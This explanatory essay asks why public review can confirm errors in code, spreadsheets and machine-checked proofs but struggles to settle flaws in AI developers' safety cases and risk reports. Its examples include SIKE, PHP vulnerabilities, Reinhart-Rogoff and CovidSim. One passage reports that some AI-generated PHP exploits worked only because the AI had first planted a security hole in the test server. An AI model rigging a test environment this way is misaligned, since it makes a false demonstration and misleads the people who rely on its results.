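# Why flaws in safety arguments are harder for the public to check than errors in code, data or proofs

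## What is an assurance argument, and what counts as a flaw in one?

An assurance argument is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some property, usually that it is safe. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, and regulators or independent reviewers read them before anyone decides to put the system into use. In the last few years, the companies that build the most capable AI models have started writing them too, and have published some of them. Anyone can now download a document in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to help anybody make a weapon, and look for flaws in it.

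Outsiders are good at finding flaws in software. Someone who suspects a bug can run the program and see whether it misbehaves, but someone who suspects that a safety argument relies on a bad assumption often has nothing to run. The question is what public review, meaning review open to anyone who has only the published material, can detect in such an argument and what it can settle. How many people take part in the review is a separate question.

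### Safety cases and risk reports

The best-known kind of assurance argument is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a given setting. The paper lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since readers should presume the system unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. A list of passed tests is therefore not a safety case unless the developer also explains why passing them is enough.

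Practitioners often draw the case as a tree. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through an example with the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" at the top. Arguments break that claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a test result or an audit record.

The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links their wider development to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases, a company in these industries typically showed that its plant was safe by following design rules. Buhl and colleagues say the accidents led people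 to doubt that following rules made companies think hard about what could go wrong. A safety case forces the company to do that thinking, but it is only as good as the thinking behind it. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false comfort, and safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for one that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Most practitioners believe safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

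Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their policies for managing severe risks, and Google DeepMind has published one. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, documents in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are, often with parts redacted. In a risk report, the developer may conclude that a risk is low, moderate or uncertain, and need not argue, as in a safety case, that one particular system meets a required standard. The first was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now commits the company to a new report every three to six months. The reports give their verdicts in words, which in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) ranged from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the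 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

### Fifty trials, no successes

An invented example shows where such an argument can go wrong. A developer worries that a new model could carry out a dangerous task from start to finish, such as breaking into a well-defended company network. It builds a test version of the task and gives the model 50 tries, and the model fails every time. The developer concludes in writing that the model cannot do the task and is therefore safe to release in this respect. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning one that claims a system is safe because it cannot do the harm.

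Part of this is plain arithmetic. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on any one try, and suppose the tries are independent. The chance of 50 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^50. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which a clean run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The bound is about 6%. If the true success rate were higher, 50 straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this and work out that the developer would need 299 straight failures to lower the bound to 1%.

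The arithmetic doesn't settle the important questions. The test network may be nothing like a real one, which is the standard worry about a proxy evaluation (a test on sample tasks that a developer uses as evidence about behaviour or ability in real use). The developer may not have tried very hard to get the model to succeed. Better instructions, extra software tools or additional training might have turned failures into successes. Even if 6% is the right number, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable, given that an attacker who can try a dozen times at that rate gets in about half the time.

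### What would settle an objection

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in an assurance argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method of building and checking these arguments, compares looking for defeaters to looking for hazards in a machine. It describes the search as a necessary part of the job and a guard against confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues use three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim.

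Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give a finer classification in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched twenty years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories. They had only six safety arguments from ten papers, which they attribute to a shortage of publicly available safety cases, and that shortage suggests how little outsiders usually see.

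These schemes mostly classify doubts by which part of the argument they challenge. For public review, it is more useful to classify them by what would show that a doubt is right. The ideal is a deciding test, which is a procedure that anyone can carry out and whose result settles whether a reported error is real. Some procedures fall short because their results don't settle the question, and others because only insiders can carry them out.

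An objector also has to be specific. Drawing on earlier work, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defeater Cards* that nobody can properly evaluate or rebut a challenge that comes without a rationale, and that a challenge with no stated scope is not falsifiable. "The testing was inadequate" has neither, whereas a person could check the claim that "the model had no internet access in the 50 trials, and with access it will succeed". The possible flaws in the 50-trial argument fall into five kinds: a wrong calculation, an invalid inference, a doubtful premise, missing evidence or a missing hazard, and a disputed standard of acceptable risk.

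**A wrong calculation** has the clearest test of the five kinds of flaw. Suppose the developer had reasoned that one success in 50 would be 2%, so no successes must mean a rate below 2%. A reader can prove this wrong from the published numbers alone. A model with a true success rate of 2% will fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time, so the result comes nowhere near ruling out that rate.

One kind of flaw is an **invalid inference**. "It cannot do it" doesn't follow from "it failed 50 times", even if the arithmetic is correct, because a model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail all 50 tries in about one run out of five. Gohar and colleagues give similar examples for small drones, such as the argument that a battery must be healthy because it has never had a fault. Readers can find errors like these from the text alone.

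But a flaw in the logic is often easy to fix. Barrett and colleagues discuss a claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover the separate stages of the response, but they support the seven-day limit only if no time is lost between stages. The developer can fix the logic by adding that condition as a premise. The reviewer then has to argue the harder question of whether there would be delays.

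**A premise may be doubtful.** The repaired version of the 50-trial argument assumes at least that the trials resemble real use and that the developer tried hard enough to get a success. The calculation also assumes, without stating it, that the trials were independent. If all 50 used the same instructions and the same broken tool, they provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than fifty.

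Outsiders can test some of these premises if they have access to the model and enough detail to rebuild the task. If an outsider gives the model better tools and it succeeds, that is strong evidence against the claim that the developer tried hard enough, but another failure shows very little. It is even harder to check whether the trials resemble real use, since nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. Barrett and colleagues also warn that a developer hoping for a reassuring answer may end up choosing proxy tasks that are less likely to bring out the dangerous ability.

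They also tried to quantify doubts of this kind. Fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as experts and estimated how likely each doubt was to be justified. The panel estimated a 68% chance that aggregated test scores miss real capabilities, and ten repeat runs produced much the same figure. Anyone could rerun this, but getting the same figure again would show only that the panel is consistent, not whether the doubt is justified. The researchers had earlier tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions and found its probabilities better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. That is mildly encouraging, but those questions had known answers to check against.

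An assurance argument can be flawed because it leaves out evidence or a hazard. For example, the developer might have run 200 trials under several set-ups and reported only the 50 that went well. The missing records would prove the omission, and an employee might be able to produce them, but an outsider usually can't tell an unreported trial from one that never happened.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a missing one is easier to spot from outside because the reader can see that the document doesn't discuss it. A model that never completes the break-in alone might still help a half-competent human complete it, and 50 solo trials don't test that. Someone who knows how real attacks work may notice the gap at once, but must still judge whether the hazard is realistic and large enough to change the conclusion. It is close to impossible to confirm that nothing important is missing.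 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes this kind of claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", where a threat model is a specific way in which an AI model might cause harm. One serious pathway left off the list would count against that claim, but no amount of searching can prove that the list is complete.

**The standard of acceptable risk can be disputed.** In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Fifty trials can't support a claim about a probability that small without much further argument about who would attempt the task and how often. UK safety regulation relies on a different kind of standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a risk stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to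 the gain.

No experiment shows that either standard is wrong. When Feakins and colleagues discuss which harms an AI safety case should count, they ask "who decides?", and the same question applies to how much risk is too much. Other industries have at least a partial answer. Car makers have an international standard for electronic systems and aircraft software has its own, but Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no counterpart. If a law or a regulator set the number, readers could check whether a safety case met it, at least where somebody can measure the quantity, though they could still think the number was a bad one.

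An objection can also be correct without affecting the conclusion. Adjudication here means deciding both whether an objection is right and whether it matters to the conclusion. An objection matters most when it undermines a load-bearing assumption, one whose failure would overturn the conclusion. In the 50-trial case, the assumption that the trials resemble real use is load-bearing. Smaller doubts can also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with just seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. A reviewer who lowers confidence in one component from 99% to 90% substantially weakens such an argument. The same reduction might barely affect an argument with several independent lines of support, and people can disagree about which kind of argument a developer has written.

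## Why can outsiders find errors in things that run?

Suppose a program crashes whenever someone types in a name longer than 200 characters. Whoever discovers this can send the maintainers a long name to try. The maintainers don't need to know whether the finder is qualified or has a grudge against them, because they can see for themselves whether the program crashes.

For outsiders to find errors in a program, it has to be public, so that anyone can get a copy and experiment on it without asking permission. One successful finder is then enough, even if ten thousand people look and only that one has the unusual combination of knowledge needed to see the problem. The finder also needs something to give other people, such as the input that triggers the crash, which they can try without understanding how the finder thought of it.

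An error can be much harder to find than to confirm. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. When an error is that easy to confirm, the finder's credentials stop mattering, so a graduate student could correct the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff once he had their spreadsheet. The same is true of any executable artifact, meaning something a machine can run or check, such as code, a spreadsheet, an evaluation suite or a formal proof.

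### The break of SIKE

Cryptography has a clear example in SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Its designers meant it to withstand attack by quantum computers, and they built it on SIDH, a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. On 5 July 2022, the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its contest for new encryption standards, according to the timeline in Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). By then, cryptographers had studied SIDH in the open for eleven years, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version of SIKE.

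In SIDH, each party applies a secret map, called an isogeny, to a public elliptic curve and publishes the resulting curve. Working out the map from the two curves alone appears to be very hard. But each party also has to publish where its map sends certain points, because otherwise they couldn't compute a shared key.

Researchers had worried about those extra points for years. *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020) used them to break several relatives of the scheme, including a group version with six or more parties, but stressed that the results did not "reveal any weakness in" SIKE. Two years later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru at KU Leuven found one. *MCSI* (2026), which proposes a related scheme, explains that the attacker needs the extra points and the degree of the secret map, both of which SIDH makes public. With these, the attacker can glue curves together into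 a higher-dimensional object and recover the map from it. The theorem behind the attack was published in 1997, before SIDH existed.

Castryck and Decru posted their paper, with working code, at the end of July 2022. On 30 July a pseudonymous user, Doge Protocol (2022), reported the attack and its running times on NIST's public forum in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. On a single processor core, the code broke Microsoft's two challenges in about 4 and 6 minutes and SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST, in about 62 minutes. Two days later the mathematician Andrew Sutherland gave a talk on the attack. In his slides, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions and promised to solve the $50,000 challenge in under five minutes as a demonstration. The original code ran in Magma, a commercial mathematics package,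 but NCC Group soon moved it to free software, as described in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*.

A sceptic could test the attack on SIKE without following the geometry behind it. They could generate a fresh SIKE key, hold back the secret half, give the attack code the public half and see an hour later whether it returned the secret. The result didn't depend on who was spreading the news, a person who went by the name Doge Protocol, or on the many experts who had thought SIKE was sound. SIKE's designers soon acknowledged that it was insecure and that nobody should use it.

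People could still ask whether the scheme was repairable. *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022), a blog post from the first days, recommended pausing any deployment and expressed hope that a tweak might rescue the scheme. Running the attack code can't settle that question, because a repaired scheme would be a new target. One possible repair was to change the starting curve, since the original attack was fastest against the one SIKE used, but *Breaking SIDH* soon proved that an efficient attack exists from any starting curve. A related scheme, CSIDH, survived because, as *MCSI* notes, it never publishes the extra points.

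### Proofs a machine can check

The SIKE code shows that a flaw exists. No such demonstration can show that a system has no flaws, much as 50 failed break-ins can't show that a model is unable to break in. But a machine can check a complete mathematical proof and establish that it has no gaps.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its users write definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones and from a short list of axioms. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Anthropic's Claude model found and wrote the proof. OpenAI released another proof later the same day, and both came with Lean versions. Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines and accompanies a 70-page paper (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof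 of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*).

Valiant's conjecture is about two formulas that look almost the same, the permanent and the determinant. Both use products made by multiplying one entry from each row of a square table of numbers, with no two entries from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all such products, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of them. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for permanents. Specifically, he conjectured that the size of any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an *n* × *n* table must grow faster than every polynomial in *n*.

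The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic proved that the circuit needs a size of at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor, and OpenAI's exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3. A polynomial *n*^*c* equals exp(*c* log *n*), and both (log *n*)^(4/3) and (log *n*)^(5/4) eventually exceed *c* log *n* however large *c* is, so either bound rules out a circuit of polynomial size.

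A human referee might need months to check 70 pages of unfamiliar argument. With the Lean version, an outsider can compile the files and use Lean's kernel to check the proofs. Aaronson thinks this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally require.

Lean takes its definitions as given, though, so somebody still has to judge whether the theorem in the file is the one people have in mind. Suppose the file accidentally defined a circuit as using only positive numbers and no subtraction. The kernel would accept a valid proof that the permanent is hard for such circuits, but mathematicians have known that since the early 1980s. The title of Anthropic's actual paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", can also be misread. A field is a number system with the four usual operations. In some fields, such as arithmetic modulo 2, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent is the determinant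 and is easy to compute. VP and VNP still differ there, but a different formula has to separate them. A reader who took the title to mean that the permanent is always hard would be wrong, and rerunning Lean would not reveal the mistake.

This remaining judgment is usually small. For another release, described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Checking is also easier if somebody wrote the statement before the proof existed. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. But Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes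 how volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it was exactly what Alpöge's code proved. Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code. One early checker, Sutherland (2026), also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick of adding the conclusion as an assumption.

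Lean's kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in the kernel and other proof checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different authors, hoping that they don't share a bug. That risk seems small compared with the risk that people misdescribe a theorem. OpenAI announced on a press call that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and then published a paper and a Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published material narrowed the claim. Lean can verify the theorem in the file, but not whether it matches what OpenAI said on the call.

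### Flaws that stayed in public code

Being able to confirm a flaw quickly doesn't help until somebody finds it. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web relied on for encryption. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message to echo back, together with the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send a single letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or private keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw about two years later, and OpenSSL's developers fixed it in April 2014. Anyone could read the code throughout that time, and once people knew what to send, they could test a server in seconds.

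The programmer Eric Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested a version of this claim in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), using the core of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a widely used Linux system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files with fewer developers. The extra developers may not be the cause, because big, complicated files attract both more developers and more mistakes. A file that many people look at may also have more *known* flaws because those people found more of them. Meneely and Williams also counted the people who changed the code, who aren't necessarily the people who read it carefully.

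A 2014 study by Meneely and other colleagues, *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, looked at reviewers instead, using about 159,000 code reviews in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size, but files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on fixing vulnerabilities before. This is still only a correlation, but it fits the SIKE story, where eleven years of general attention didn't make up for the lack of somebody who knew the right theorem.

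AI models have made expert attention much easier to get, but it still isn't exhaustive. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large majority of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. In the more prominent one, if a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could exploit that to run code on the server. The security firm Calif found this flaw with the help of an OpenAI model, and a team at Wiz, a Google subsidiary, found the flaws independently using OpenAI and Google models (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

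Parts of the problem had been visible for years. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* traces it to a harmless-looking bug report from 2020 and says that an outside audit came across it again in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) instead says that one of PHP's own developers noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing something else from that audit. Both agree that nobody at the time had shown how to exploit it. PHP's security team considered several fixes, each with serious drawbacks, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The concern was plausible but had lost out to other work for two years. After Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, fixing the flaw almost immediately became the Foundation's top security priority.

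Earlier AI audits had not produced that demonstration. The Foundation had already scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that year, and Calif expected to find nothing critical because it assumed that every lab had already checked the code. Calif credits its success to asking questions based on a similar PHP flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser had found in 2004. Bergmann (2026), in *The wrong crash*, then turned what the two flaws had in common into a rule that a program could check. The check exposed another critical flaw that the October fixes had missed, and PHP's developers fixed it on 19 November.

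When claims are easy to test, people can also reject the false ones, which matters when AI tools produce so many. Within hours of the October release, people had posted thousands of supposed attacks online. Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, urged readers to run the attacks on an ordinary PHP server and see them fail. Several worked only because the AI that wrote them had first added a security hole to the test server. Anyone repeating a demonstration therefore has to run it on a system that hasn't been altered to make it work.

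Taylor concluded that there was no working attack outside the laboratory. The security researcher James Pavur tested this by putting the key to $500 of bitcoin on a cheap PHP server and inviting anyone online to steal it. Tens of thousands of people tried, and one succeeded, using the October flaw. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, Pavur (2026) concluded that the attack definitely worked in the real world, and one success is enough to show that. Pavur also asked whether fairly unskilled attackers could do it with AI, and answered "not yet". That seems a reasonable conclusion from so many failures, but the same doubts apply to it as to the 50-trial argument.

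## What happens when one study contains both a coding error and a contested judgment?

Most research is less tidy than a program or a formal proof because it combines calculations that other people can rerun with choices about data and method that they can only argue over. Two influential studies, one about government debt and one about COVID-19, drew criticism of both. In each case, outsiders resolved the complaints about the calculation within weeks of getting the files, but the argument about the choices lasted much longer.

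### The spreadsheet behind *Growth in a Time of Debt*

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Reinhart and Rogoff sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in each of 20 advanced economies into four groups, according to the country's public debt relative to its GDP (the value of what it produces in a year). Growth averaged roughly 3% to 4% a year in the three lower groups, but −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut deficits often cited the paper. Herndon, Ash and Pollin point out in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013) that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence on debt and growth in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed.

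Thomas Herndon was a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trying to reproduce the paper for a course that Michael Ash and Robert Pollin taught. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their historical data online, but not the details of which series, years and methods they had used, and Herndon couldn't get their numbers. Pollin's first reaction, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), was "he's a student; he's got to be wrong". Pollin writes in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication of Reinhart and Rogoff* (2014) that Herndon asked for the full documentation three times. Reinhart sent the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted their critique eleven days later.

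One mistake was plain once the critics had the file. The formula for the average covered rows 30 to 44, but the data ran to row 49, so it left out the first five countries alphabetically: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted this the night they received the critique, and in a fuller reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they wrote that their critics "accurately point out the coding error".

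By then the paper had been out for almost three years. Economists and governments had read it closely, but they couldn't have found the mistake because they didn't have the file containing the formula. The economist Dean Baker had emailed Reinhart for the data in 2010 and got no answer. Rogoff (2013) later said in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* that the email's tone had been insulting. Even after the critique appeared, Reinhart said she and Rogoff would prefer that Herndon, Ash and Pollin not share the spreadsheet. So nearly everyone else accepted that the formula was wrong because both sides agreed it was, without seeing the error in the original file.

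### How much the formula mattered

Herndon and colleagues' corrected figure for growth above the 90% line was 2.2%, not −0.1%. The formula error was one of three main problems they listed, and fixing it alone would have changed the result very little. Many people still attributed the whole gap to it. The World Economic Forum's guide did so, and a blog post had the headline *Global move to austerity based on mistake in Excel* (2013).

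They also objected that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out several years of data from the late 1940s and 1950 for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had debts above 90% of GDP. They objected to the weighting as well, because Reinhart and Rogoff calculated one average for each country and then averaged those, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with 19. Herndon and colleagues gave every year of every country equal weight.

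With none of the three problems, growth above 90% comes to 2.2%, and with all three it comes to 0.0%. (A slip in copying New Zealand's figure accounts for the last tenth of a point.) Herndon and colleagues also worked out the combinations in between:

| Problem | Growth if this is the only problem | Growth if this is the only one fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Formula misses five countries | 1.9% | 0.3% |
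| Early postwar years left out | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Every country counts equally | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Each of the three problems alone lowers the figure by 0.3 points, which adds up to 0.9, but together they lower it by 2.2. New Zealand explains most of the difference. Its debt was above 90% of GDP in five years, 1946 to 1949 and 1951, and its growth over those years averaged 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff's data included only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. That year hardly matters if every year counts equally, because it is one of about a hundred, but it makes up a seventh of the average if every country counts equally.

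The formula error changed the average less because most of the countries it omitted had no years with debt above 90% in the data. Austria and Denmark never had debt that high, and the only such years for Australia and Canada were already missing from the data. That leaves Belgium, and adding it to the other seven countries raises the average from 0.0% to 0.3%.

The table also shows why the two sides could disagree even about the arithmetic. Rogoff attributed most of the difference to the weighting. Pollin and Ash, in *Reply to Prof. Hamilton regarding "Reinhart-Rogoff Data Problems"*, insisted that it came from the combination of problems. Adding the weighting to a calculation without the other problems lowers the result by 0.3 points, but removing it from the flawed calculation raises the result by 1.7, so the weighting has no single correct share of the difference. The two sides did come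 to agree about the formula error. Pollin wrote in 2014 that if it had been the only problem, there would have been nothing significant to discuss.

### The argument that continued

Reinhart and Rogoff defended the missing years by saying that they had only just added those figures to their data set and had not yet checked them. The Daily Beast's *Rogoff and Reinhart respond* found this convincing because the two economists used the figures in later work. Herndon and colleagues disagreed, replying that the paper included the United States for 1946 to 1949, when its economy shrank in three years out of four, and that nobody had explained the different treatment. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), the two economists said they had also left out Spain in the 1960s because their sources conflicted. Spain then had low debt and fast growth, so including it would have helped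 their case. This is some evidence against deliberate slanting, but it doesn't explain why they treated the United States differently. Readers can see from the spreadsheet which years are missing, but they can't tell from it whether the data were good enough to use.

The weighting is even harder to settle. In Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff data problems*, the economist James Hamilton explained why, using Greece, which had 19 high-debt years, and the United States, which had four. If a given level of debt goes with the same expected growth in every country, then there are 23 observations of one number, and it makes sense to average them all. But if Greece and the United States would grow at different rates even with equal debts, and the aim is to describe a typical country, then the two countries should be weighted more equally. Hamilton thought the best estimate under this second view would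 be somewhere between the two sides' figures. Herndon and colleagues themselves accepted that 19 similar years in a row may not carry 19 times as much information as one. Researchers who analyse the same data separately often make different choices on questions like this.

Recalculation can't determine which weighting is right, but it can show how much the result depends on the weighting. With the formula corrected and Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting kept, average growth at debt above 90% of GDP is 0.3% without the early postwar years and 1.9% with them. Pollin and Ash argued that a result used to guide policy should hold under any defensible way of averaging. The −0.1% figure fails that test whichever side is right about the weighting.

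Reinhart and Rogoff said they had always relied more on the median, which is less sensitive to extreme years. But when they restored the missing data and kept their own weighting, that also changed the median. In the original paper, median growth fell from 2.9% to 1.6% as debt passed 90%, but in the corrected version it fell only to 2.5%.

By this stage the two sides were close on the averages but disagreed about what they meant. A 2012 paper by Reinhart, Rogoff and Vincent Reinhart, with longer data, had put average growth at about 2.3% when debt was above 90% of GDP, against their critics' 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff argued that growing one point more slowly for two decades leaves a country much poorer. Herndon and colleagues thought the important finding was that growth didn't drop sharply at 90%. Rogoff replied that he and Reinhart had never meant that it did, any more than a 55 mph speed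 limit implies that a crash is unlikely at 54 and near certain at 56.

None of this shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth makes debt pile up, which Hamilton considered a much more legitimate question than the weighting. Supply Side Liberal's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* (2013) found no evidence that high debt slows growth. Reinhart and Rogoff answered that high-debt episodes last 23 years on average, too long for recessions alone to explain. Anyone can recalculate the averages, but doing so won't show which way the causation runs.

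### Rerunning an epidemic model

The second case began with Report 9, which Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. It used CovidSim, a program that simulates individuals infecting each other at home, at work, and in schools and universities. Report 9 suggested that up to half a million people in Britain could die if the government did nothing. According to the University of Cambridge, many people cite the report as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that followed.

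The group did not publish the code immediately. The programmer John Carmack, who had helped to prepare it for release, described the original as a single 15,000-line file that people had worked on for a decade. He still welcomed the release, in posts reproduced in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. Others were scathing, and one review that circulated in May 2020 suggested defunding all academic epidemiology and leaving such models to insurers, who employ software engineers to test them. Jones (2020), in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, made the more careful point that a prediction depends on the accuracy of both the model and the code that implements it. Jones was appealing for reviewers, after having little luck finding any for earlier models.

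Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then checked whether the code reproduced the published results. He had co-founded CODECHECK, a project whose members rerun the programs behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. His output was identical to the files that Ferguson supplied for comparison, and most differences from the report's own numbers were under 5%.

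That was a good but narrow result for Imperial. Reproducing a result means running the same code on the same inputs and getting the same output. This can catch authors who mistyped their numbers, made them up or lost track of how they got them, but not an input that is wrong about the world, because the person repeating the work uses the same input. Cambridge made clear in its announcement that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* went further and described the check as confirming the "reproducibility and quality" of the code. Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence of quality, since a badly written program can make the same mistakes every time it runs.

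### Which inputs mattered

Researchers working on behalf of a Royal Society initiative examined the program's inputs and published their results in 2021. The program had 940 inputs, many of which had no bearing on COVID-19, such as the settings for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers tested 60 and selected the 19 that affected the predictions most. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios from Report 9.

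In the stricter scenario, the government closes schools and imposes social distancing whenever weekly intensive care admissions pass 60, and relaxes these measures when admissions fall below 15. Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths under this policy. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few unlikely runs had five or six times Report 9's figure, or around 50,000 deaths.

The three most influential inputs were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how well social distancing works, and how soon people with suspected infections begin to isolate. Together they accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the other. The last two depend on how people and governments behave, so nobody could find the right values by reading the code.

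The real uncertainty seems to have been in the assumptions rather than in the code that the public argued about, though it is a little unfair to compare differences of under 5% with a factor of five or six. The 5% measures how closely repeated calculations agree, not how wrong they might all be. The factor of five or six also depends on judgment, because the researchers had to choose how far to vary the inputs. They varied one input by 20%, for example, and admitted that 15% would have been just as reasonable.

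If anything, their ranges understated the uncertainty, since Britain's actual death toll mostly fell outside them in both scenarios. The researchers pointed to uncertainties they had not varied, including how fast the virus spread at the start and whether the model left out important processes. They also stressed that Report 9 had never claimed to match the death counts of the following months. Its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once, which a model can get right even if its numbers are badly wrong.

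It is harder to say where public attention went, since nobody seems to have measured it. The loudest complaints in May 2020 were about the code, and the announcements from Cambridge and Imperial mainly answered those complaints. But the critics cared about code quality because, they argued, a group that hasn't tested its software properly can't know that the program works as intended, and may have been careless elsewhere too.

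This was a fair reason for doubt before anyone had rerun the program, and Eglen's check removed only some of that doubt. If the original contained a bug that survived the clean-up, both versions would produce the same wrong numbers. The Royal Society researchers also reproduced Report 9 exactly with the original, unpublished version, but only on one cloud computing service, and they failed on an ordinary Linux machine. A better safeguard is to write a different model from scratch and see whether its results support the same policy, though the two models could still share a false assumption. It is also hard to judge the size or direction of any error from how messy the code is, and a well-written CovidSim would have given much the same forecast from the same inputs.

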